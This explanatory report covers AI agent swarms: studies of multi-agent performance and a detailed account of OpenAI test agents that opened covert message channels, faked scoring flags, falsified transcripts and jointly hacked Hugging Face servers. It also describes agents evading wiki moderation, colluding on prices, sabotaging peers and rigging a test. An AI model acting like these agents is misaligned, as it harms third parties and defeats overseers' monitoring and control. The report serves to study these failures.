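A company can also halt progress between generations by declining to start the next training run. This reply depends less on good tests than the others do, because a company can schedule a pause without first finding a fault. But it assumes that the company also restricts its existing model, which could otherwise keep doing research during the pause, and that rivals don't use the time to overtake. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it, but that the systems for verifying this still have to be built.

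## How agents learn to work as a group, and what numbers add

The argument from swarms starts with the claims that agents working at the same time can organise themselves, and that the group can do things its members could not or would not do alone. Until 2026 there was little evidence for either, because most attempts to make AI agents cooperate had worked poorly. OpenAI has since trained models to work in groups, and several research teams have measured how much a group adds to what one agent can do.

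### How a swarm divides its work

An agent can keep only a limited amount of text in view, and its operators usually cap the computing power it may use. It can run out of either on a long job. An agent in a swarm can record what it has tried and found, so that a successor can carry on from there. Agents working at the same time can use the same record to see which tasks others have taken. A swarm therefore needs little beyond a goal, a place to post messages and somewhere to store files.

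Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a swarm of 45 agents. The company told them all to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects and review each other's findings. Each agent had its own virtual computer and access to a shared forum. The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, although their instructions gave none of them a special role. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and real.

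In other systems, people fix the roles in advance. In Anthropic's *Multi-agent research system*, one agent plans how to answer a user's question and creates other agents that search in parallel. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* contrasts this common pattern, a single decision-maker with many sub-agents, with the swarm that attacked Hugging Face, where agents became leaders largely because of the information they had found and shared. Fixed roles make it easier to see what each agent was supposed to do. But the designer has to guess how a task will divide, and a wrong guess wastes effort.

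### Training agents together

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who did pioneering work on AI that plays poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy, has long thought that designers prescribe too much. In June 2025, in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he compared the AI systems of the time to cavemen because each worked alone, with no civilisation to draw on. He thought the usual ways of making agents cooperate relied too much on designers' guidance to work at a larger scale.

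The newsletter Understanding AI has pieced together OpenAI's alternative from Brown's later interviews. The company now trains some models in environments that contain other agents, gives them tools for sending messages, and encourages them to reach objectives together. Brown called this very difficult, because earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone and incoming messages disrupted their work. He credits the eventual success mainly to models becoming more general and powerful.

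If this training rewards every agent for the group's result, it can reinforce a helpful message to another agent just as it reinforces good code. It can also reinforce going along with other agents when that raises the score.

According to Brown, OpenAI meant its models to cooperate but left them to work out how. The claim that agents organise themselves in ways no developer planned is therefore only partly true of these models. Their teamwork is weaker evidence that swarms arise by accident than it first appears, but it is good evidence that a company can train agents to cooperate without controlling what they cooperate on.

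General ability doesn't seem to be enough for good teamwork. Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. In the 80-agent swarms, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but they completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and completed its changes. Giving the agents fixed roles or a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

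### From computing power to ability

In 2024 OpenAI's o1 model showed that AI gives better answers when it uses more computing power to reason before replying. A swarm is another way to use more computing power on a problem, with many agents reasoning at once instead of one reasoning for longer.

Splitting a job can also save memory. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* gives the example of five subtasks that don't depend on each other. Models store information about every earlier token (a word or part of a word) so that they can refer back to it. If one agent spends 10,000 tokens on each subtask in turn, it begins the fifth with 40,000 tokens of irrelevant work in memory. Five agents working in parallel would each start without any work from the other subtasks in memory.

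Numbers help most when the agents make independent attempts at a problem whose answer is easy to check. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The group almost always succeeds, even though no agent has become more capable. Reaching a 95% chance takes roughly 3/p attempts, where p is the chance of success per attempt, so harder problems quickly require enormous groups.

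| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 300 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.03% | 1% | 63% |

The calculation assumes that agents fail independently, but copies of one model share weaknesses and so tend to fail on the same problems. Suppose the average success rate is still 1%, but each attempt has a 2% chance of success on half of the problems and no chance on the other half. After 300 attempts at each problem, the group has solved about 50% of the problems instead of 95%, and further attempts add almost nothing.

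Copies can make very similar choices. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same moment in an early version of the game experiment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. When it asked a swarm to build something impressive, with no further guidance, over half of the agents chose one of two kinds of program.

The ability to check answers matters just as much. Without it, 300 attempts with a 1% chance of success each produce about three right answers and 297 wrong ones, with no way to tell them apart. Voting is an unreliable substitute for checking because it amplifies the agents' existing tendency to be right or wrong. If 101 independent agents choose between two options, the majority is right about 98% of the time when each agent is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time when each is right 40% of the time.

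Agents that divide a task among themselves also have to communicate. A group of n agents contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for 10 agents, 4,950 for 100 and about 50 million for 10,000. A message board removes the need for a separate channel between each pair, but the agents still have to read the messages. If 10,000 agents each post one note and every agent reads every note, the total is about 100 million readings.

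### When several agents beat one

The broadest controlled comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). It compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks, for 260 combinations in all. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In the others, the agents debated as equals, reported to a coordinator, or did both. Every team had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget as the single agent, so the single agent could work for longer than any one team member.

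| Task | Change in average success rate with a team, from worst to best kind of team |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

The percentages are relative. In financial analysis, the single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and a team with a coordinator 63.1%. An analyst's question splits naturally into parts, such as regulatory filings and news, which different agents can study at once. Crafting an object in Minecraft doesn't split as naturally, and a single agent did it in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and making the object. A team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, a needless inventory check to another and the crafting to a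 third, and used up its budget on messages.

Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. With only six benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether this is due more to the high starting point or to the kind of task. The formula Kim and colleagues fitted explains 37% of the variation in results, although it correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of the cases held back for testing.

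By their figures, teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. They also report that errors multiplied 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked separately, and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator that checked the work. These larger figures estimate how much extra computation coordination failures caused, not how often teams failed.

A Stanford study of reasoning from text reached a similar conclusion. According to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents*, one agent almost always matched or beat five kinds of team given the same amount of computing, because each handover can lose information. Teams did better when the researchers badly corrupted the text, and they gained more when the underlying model was weak.

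Both studies test whether a team makes better use of a fixed budget than a single agent. A company with plenty of computing power would instead want to know whether a team can benefit from more of it after a single agent has stopped improving. The models in these studies are also old by late 2026, and the researchers had not trained them to work together.

Studies that vary the number of agents often find a best size. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), each agent used the fewest tokens to build an application when there were about eight agents, and more in larger groups. Token use doesn't measure the quality of the application. Researchers at NTT Research and Harvard University used a game in which each agent sees part of a flag and the group must agree on the country. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, a Croatian report on the study, gives the best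 number as 16. Smaller groups saw too little of the flag, and larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed each other's guesses. There is no reason to expect the same number in other tasks.

Searching for security flaws is much easier to divide among agents. In Anthropic's experiment, 45 cooperating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents that each searched an assigned section of code without communicating found 21 using 6.5 million. The swarm found about 9.9 flaws per million tokens, compared with 3.2 for the separate agents, mainly because it could search wherever flaws seemed most likely. Roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the sections assigned to the separate agents. Within those sections, Anthropic considers the two methods about equally efficient, and the swarm missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found.

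### Speed or new abilities

Much of the benefit of large groups may be speed. Understanding AI, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, reports that the biggest improvement came from going from one agent to ten. Given two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

On the other hand, researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, reported in September that teams beat single agents on some benchmarks even when the single agents had ample time and resources. On one task, only a team succeeded. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way. If this result holds more widely, groups can do things that their members can't do alone, however much time they have. So far, though, the evidence comes from a few examples.

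Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, has estimated how much speed a swarm gains from extra agents, and at what cost. In his estimate, n agents finish a task n^λ times as fast as one agent. The exponent λ, which also appears in the growth model of AI research, measures how well work divides among many workers, and λ = 1 means no effort is wasted. Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so a hundred agents would finish 10 to 25 times as fast as one, at 4 to 10 times the total cost.

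According to Ord, economists' estimates for human teams are similar. Economists estimate the returns to research, r, from the record of human researchers, so if swarms of agents waste effort at about the same rate as people do, replacing people with agents gives no reason to revise r. The figure could rise as companies get better at training agents to cooperate.

### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

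In September 2026 OpenAI used a very large swarm of agents to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The agents proved that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians had been trying to find out whether this could happen for about 90 years.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company set groups of agents to work on several famous open questions, after hearing rumours that others had solved two such problems. Agents could send messages only within their own group. For Navier–Stokes, people asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the internal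 friction that resists flow.

OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. It used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. It also switched the agents to a newer version of the model partway through. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

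The Navier–Stokes effort used about 130 billion tokens and 2.7 million messages. If 10,000 agents did this work, each averaged about 13 million tokens and 270 messages. That many agents could form about 50 million pairs, so most pairs can't have exchanged a private message. Company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

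OpenAI never tried the problem with fewer than 10,000 agents, so the result doesn't show that one agent would have failed. Brown said that 1,000 might have done nearly as well, and that he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent", because the model itself was so powerful. People also steered the agents, and the model changed during the run, which makes the effect of the number of agents even harder to isolate. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

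The swarm may still have saved a lot of time. With Ord's range for λ, one agent would have needed 100 to 630 times as long as the swarm, or between one and six years. A thousand agents would have needed about 12 to 18 days. Ord made his estimate for a different model, and no one knows whether a single agent could keep up productive work for years, so these figures are only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

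### Naam on a million agents

Ramez Naam doubts that AI's self-improvement loop is strong enough for an intelligence explosion. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026), he argues that adding agents mostly makes AI faster and does much less to help it solve harder problems, which is what he means by intelligence. He agrees that Amodei's imagined "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would be extraordinary, but points out that it assumes each member is a genius, and that a large number of lesser minds wouldn't supply that genius.

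He criticises forecasts in which the number of researchers matters a great deal. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth assume in their model that twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. In a 2026 paper, Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, which is a λ of about 1.4.

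Naam finds nothing like this in experiments with large groups. The clearest results look logarithmic at best, meaning that each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount to the score. If the first tenfold increase adds five points, a million agents score only 30 points more than one. He also cites OpenAI data in which token use per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold.

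The results for Opus 5.5 and Brown's remarks about Navier–Stokes support Naam. So does the fact that a million copies working independently are unlikely to solve a problem on which each has a one-in-a-billion chance. The Microsoft and Berkeley study is evidence against him, though still thin. His figure for experiments is less persuasive, because the supply of chips limits how many experiments a company can run, however many agents it has.

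Measuring intelligence by test scores is also a problem because scores can't rise above 100%. They have to level off as a group approaches that limit, even if larger groups would keep gaining on harder tests.

It matters more whether AI research needs the kind of intelligence that adding agents doesn't supply. Understanding AI points out that a swarm can bring the next, smarter model sooner by running experiments, even though the swarm itself doesn't get smarter. Ord's range for λ also implies that the returns from adding agents are much better than logarithmic. Naam replies that a self-sustaining loop probably needs repeated conceptual breakthroughs, which parallel search is poor at producing. If testing many small ideas is enough instead, swarms could contribute a lot.

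Brown doesn't expect a hundredfold speed-up of AI research soon, but does not rule out a threefold one. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* offers a reason for expecting modest gains. How much research a field can absorb at once depends on how well it can divide the work and combine the results, and extra agents beyond that limit add little. Better ways of organising agents would raise the limit, and Naam accepts that they could change his conclusion.

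So Naam has a good case that a million copies of today's models would not amount to a superintelligence. His argument is less reassuring about harmful swarms, because an attacker who is faster than the defenders doesn't have to be cleverer. Ayham Boucher of Cornell University told CBS News that agents could settle on a plan very quickly, while human cybersecurity experts would first have to assemble and talk.

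### Groupthink

A group can also make worse decisions than one member would with all the group's information. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks. Suppose four people must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same two points in favour of Anna, and each knows a different point in favour of Ben, so everyone starts out preferring Anna. Together they know four points for Ben and two for Anna, but they will discover this only if they mention what the others don't know and take each other seriously.

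Anthropic gave groups of four agents tasks like this, with 400 trials for each model. Most models' groups chose correctly in 17% to 36% of trials, worse than tossing a coin, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) found a similar gap. Groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the information. The groups scored low partly because the tasks are designed so that the shared facts point to the wrong answer. But real decisions can have the same structure, for example when only one agent has noticed a safety problem.

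Groups of Anthropic's Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, so better models may overcome much of the problem. But Azhar and Warren (2026) note in *Why one AI is better than four* that nobody knows why Mythos 5 did so well. They had earlier found that blending several models' answers kept only about a quarter of the good ideas that came from a single model.

Agents with similar habits can cause trouble even when they don't discuss anything. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They all arrived at the same solution, a program that requested a slot up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

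Mixing different models might help. According to destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?*, the NTT and Harvard researchers found that teams of models with complementary strengths did better than teams of copies of one model, and that clear human instructions improved results more than extra agents did. In Anthropic's fantasy game, by contrast, the choice of instructions hardly mattered, so the value of human direction probably depends on the task.

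### Trusting the wrong agent

Training agents to cooperate could make them too ready to believe each other. The other agents in a company's own swarm are usually copies with the same task, but agents they meet on the open internet may work for someone else. Understanding AI raises the possibility that outsiders could trick cooperative agents into working against their own users, or that agents could talk each other into goals that none of their users wanted.

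Anthropic tested how well its models notice a liar. An agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any report might be false. The reports overlapped, so the agent could notice that one scout kept contradicting the others. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its route choices correctly, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.

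Making agents more suspicious would not solve the problem, because an agent that doubts the lying scout must still be able to believe the one colleague who disagrees with everyone else in a hidden-profile task. Anthropic argues that people manage this with the help of institutions such as courts, peer review and personal reputation, which have no equivalent yet among agents. Training may solve part of the problem. Stengel-Eskin's *Multi-Model Training for Multi-Agent Communication Skills* describes games between a speaker and a listener that teach models to express the right degree of confidence and to accept good arguments while resisting bad ones.

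Agents can also cooperate in ways that harm other people. Anthropic had between three and eight agents compete as sellers, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they could exchange private messages, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without messages, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

But copies of a model don't always cooperate. Anthropic gave three copies the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell them about each other. With every model it tested, the copies soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out of accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement.

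With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. That is better than sabotage, but some of the truces went against the users' interests. In several runs, the agents arranged a contest to see which programming language performed best. In one, the agent using Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents gave up the work they had been told to do.

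## What the OpenAI agents did in the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents found a way to exchange messages during a hacking test that OpenAI meant each agent to take alone. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to do either. The incident is the most important evidence for the argument from swarms, because the agents organised themselves in a test that wasn't designed to see whether they would.

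*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the agents' messages and chains of thought. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August, with a summary titled *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Claims in these accounts about what an agent believed or wanted are usually based on its chain of thought, which may not show everything that shaped its behaviour.

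### A test that many agents could not pass

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known security flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag, which proves that the attack worked. The instructions allow no other route. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the flaw can't be used this way in 30% to 40% of the tasks, so an agent that follows the instructions can't solve them. When OpenAI's models were tested, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of them.

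From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test, some with enough computing budget to continue for days. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and automatic reviews that come with OpenAI's products.

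The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with one another, but they all used the same internal service for downloading software. Agents had already found that they could leave messages there. On 12 May, during training, one left a note asking others for a file it needed. Later that month, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert found similar behaviour, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

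In early July the agents' activity overloaded the service and crashed it. OpenAI rebuilt it, unintentionally erasing the messages, and then resumed testing. The leaders handling the outage did not realise how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these as several missed chances to prevent the attack.

### From a request for help to an organisation

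On the evening of 8 July, an agent decided that its task was impossible. The agent, which had named itself PHASEONE10841 after the task, had noticed other agents using the same service, so it left a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. Many of the agents expressed excitement at finding others, with one writing, "We've found other agents!" Other agents had started a smaller message board about five hours earlier without PHASEONE10841's knowledge, so the idea did not depend on one unusual agent.

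Within hours, the group had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. Submitting the flag would have earned full marks, but the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would examine how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The group spent most of the next four days trying to fool the check they expected, and OpenAI found that this did not improve their scores.

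About ten hours after the founder's first message, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent thanked the founder and took over as the group's main coordinator. It wrote in its reasoning that too many agents were duplicating work and that it should find a way to delegate instead of doing everything itself. It then sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

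Agents that accepted an assignment often passed part of it on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Nobody had appointed the coordinator, but it had the founder's notes and the budget to use them.

The result was less orderly than the phrase "sprawling hierarchy" in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) suggests. Nine out of 30 is a small sample, so the true share could be from about 17% to 48%. The coordinator's share of assignments also fell from about 20% on its first day to about 5% two days later, as others took on the same role. Most messages were not orders. By a rough automatic count, agents shared information or ideas in about 37,000 messages and asked questions or made requests in 19,000. Fewer than 4,000 dealt with coordination, such as claiming a task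 or asking others to pause.

### Holds, vetoes and signatures

Hundreds of agents using the same files and tools soon got in each other's way. They began to post HOLD to get others to pause and VETO to block a proposal, and they named "owners" for shared files and projects.

Some agents took these rules seriously. In one team, a file that everyone needed disappeared and its owner stopped replying. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to change the file. It looked up what another agent had done in a similar case, announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. Other agents followed the form of the rules but ignored their purpose. One invited vetoes on a risky proposal but waited only about 40 seconds before going ahead. In another case, an agent complained that a colleague had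 ignored its requests to pause.

The agents picked up new customs by imitating one another. On 9 July an agent set up a personal mailbox, but it went unused. About five hours later a different agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, had the same idea and told the other agents, who gradually copied it. On 13 July an agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action. Agents responded by signing important messages cryptographically so that others could check who had written them. At least 19 agents sent 429 signed messages that day, although at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

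These customs resemble the institutions that Anthropic thinks agents lack, such as ways to establish a reputation. But they mostly governed how agents shared tools, and rarely whether the group should be doing what it was doing. In one exception, an agent that had gained access to an email account proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and invited the others to consent or object. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed.

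Deferring to the group could also remove a restraint. One agent stopped before running unauthorised code at Hugging Face because its instructions did not cover attacks on outside companies. Then another agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. The argument from swarms depends on agents doing in a group what they would decline to do on their own judgement, and this is the clearest example. But it is one anecdote, and nobody has measured how often this happened.

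### Agents that gave up their own chances

The group could learn some things only if an agent ended its run or risked its own task. An agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it could never see how the scoring worked afterwards, but it could arrange for information to reach the others. Other experiments risked breaking the agent's task beyond repair. An agent working alone would have had no use for either kind of experiment, however long it ran, because it could not have used the result. Wijk and colleagues count this among the ways the group achieved things its members could not achieve alone.

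The coordinator assigned some agents as recruiters. They looked for volunteers among agents that had little budget left or were "poisoned", the group's word for having already seen the flag in a way they expected the scorer to penalize. When one volunteer tried to delay its experiment by two hours, another agent pressed it to keep its promise because the result would "save hundreds". The volunteer wrote that it was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget, but apparently went ahead. A third agent was told that it could proceed only if it accepted "permadeath".

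One agent volunteered for a test that might crash its system, announced what it was about to do, and never posted again. Within ten minutes, the others were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

These episodes are the most striking in either report, but they are weaker evidence of devotion than they seem. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing, and could give it up to run an experiment that would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. The others could then expect three more passes in total. An agent that cares only about its own score would refuse, but one that values another agent's pass at just 2% of its own would accept, because 300 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.06, which is more than 0.05. An agent that considers itself poisoned has even less to lose. One that still had a very large budget made this calculation explicitly: "Our own utility maybe already near zero.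 Sacrifice rational."

The agent that first proposed one of these experiments decided not to run its own version. As its submission approached, it judged that the risk to its score outweighed the little the other agents would learn, and it removed what it had set up.

### The attack

On 9 July the founder found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that looked relevant to the test, and asked whether anyone had login details. The next morning an agent found working credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July the same agent found a security flaw that let it read private data from Hugging Face's servers. A second agent confirmed the discovery and shared it.

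Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects. Participation in the attack among the 533 agents active on the board in this period rose from about 20% to over 90%, although some may have joined only briefly. They split the work into "lanes", and new coordinators assigned agents to them. The earlier coordinator sent some assignments but did not lead the attack, and it seemed to become less involved when other agents found no link between Hugging Face's systems and the software they had to break into for the test.

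According to OpenAI, agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They started with control of part of one server and gained administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, at the height of the attack, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, though nobody had knowingly stopped them. They included all eleven that the investigators identified as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended them but don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the breach three days later. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but not whose. On 20 July, after a separate alert, OpenAI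 traced the attack to its own test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

The agents generally understood that the attack was outside their task. Some limited what they did, for example by refusing to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, and a few left the group on ethical grounds. But these doubts seldom changed an agent's behavior. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that had thought of warning a human, but none did. Their reasons included that reporting was not their task and that they saw no easy way to do it.

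The participation rate of over 90% applies only to the 1,200 agents on the board. They were a small minority of the agents OpenAI had started, and many had found the board while looking for a way to cheat. These agents readily joined an attack that was already under way, but the rate can't be generalized to all of OpenAI's agents.

Agents also falsified their own transcripts, putting false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 (roughly 7%). All the examples found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning suggests they wanted to fool the imagined scorer rather than people. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different logs, but someone who read only OpenAI's report could easily underestimate the problem.

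### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The investigators concluded that most of the agents hoped to learn how the test was scored, perhaps from records of earlier attempts stored at Hugging Face. They had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list every motive it could find. Cotra had expected the agents to be stealing answers, but by the time of the attack the agents already knew how to produce the flags.

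| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring program, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining credentials or systems that the group could use | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
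| Helping other agents or returning a favour | 21 |

The model labeled the scoring as the main motive for about 60% of agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and think the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear plan and joined hoping to find something worth sharing.

OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on a simpler motive, describing agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online and hoped to steal them from Hugging Face. But OpenAI agrees in its summary that, days after they had the flags, many agents continued the attack because of what they believed about the scorer. The two accounts therefore differ mostly in emphasis, and in both the agents' purpose was to pass the test.

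### How far to trust the reconstruction

The agents' messages, the times they joined and the damage to Hugging Face are observations supported by several separate records. To check that their data was nearly complete, Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent try to trace 100 random messages to their authors. It found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. The agents' motives and how well they worked together are matters of interpretation.

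The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, and nearly all their evidence comes from 7 to 13 July. The terms excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so the report paraphrases other passages. Wijk and colleagues write that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

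METR's reliance on companies' cooperation put some pressure on its judgement, as it did at Anthropic. The investigators say they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

A more serious limitation is that people could read only a tiny part of the evidence. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free computing to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, and it wrote over a thousand pages of findings. Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, so it may have made them seem better coordinated, or less deceptive, than they were. Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators saw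 no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

The investigators' findings changed considerably as they got more access. On their second visit they had about 285 transcripts, and OpenAI later estimated that these covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. An earlier search for deception missed the successful falsifications, which the investigators learned of on the third visit. Their count of agents that falsified records is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

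### The German wiki and other incidents

Other agents had found a meeting place before the Hugging Face group did. In late August, researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, were searching the internet for traces of unauthorised agents. Reuters reported that they found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, an old German wiki for programmers that anyone could edit. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives the total as 18,000 messages, posted over six weeks under 3,700 names. The agents shared test answers and ways around their restrictions.

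According to Willison's timeline, the agents noticed on 19 June that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names beginning ZZZ. Some agents had also posed as the wiki's administrator. Activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI had shut the agents down, but resumed briefly in early July.

Unlike the Hugging Face attackers, these agents had permission to use the web, Fortune (2026) reports, so they did not have to break out of anything to reach the wiki. Researchers think they were a separate swarm. Their work may also have been different. Ars Technica describes the activity as probably a test of hacking ability, but one of the backed-up pages was about construction wages, which suggests an ordinary research question.

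OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, long-running agents and messages from other agents, but the wiki suggests that at least part of the pattern was common. OpenAI's review of its training records also suggests this. In rare cases, agents with no collaboration tool had learned to communicate through improvised channels, and training had reinforced the habit. Over one training run, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply.

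OpenAI told Reuters that the wiki activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and did not belong in a report on that incident. It also disputed that the activity was hacking, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) criticises the company for keeping quiet about the activity for weeks. Volunteers have since found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. Most of the finds are small. Much of this is unconfirmed, and most of the new sites have not been linked to any company, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

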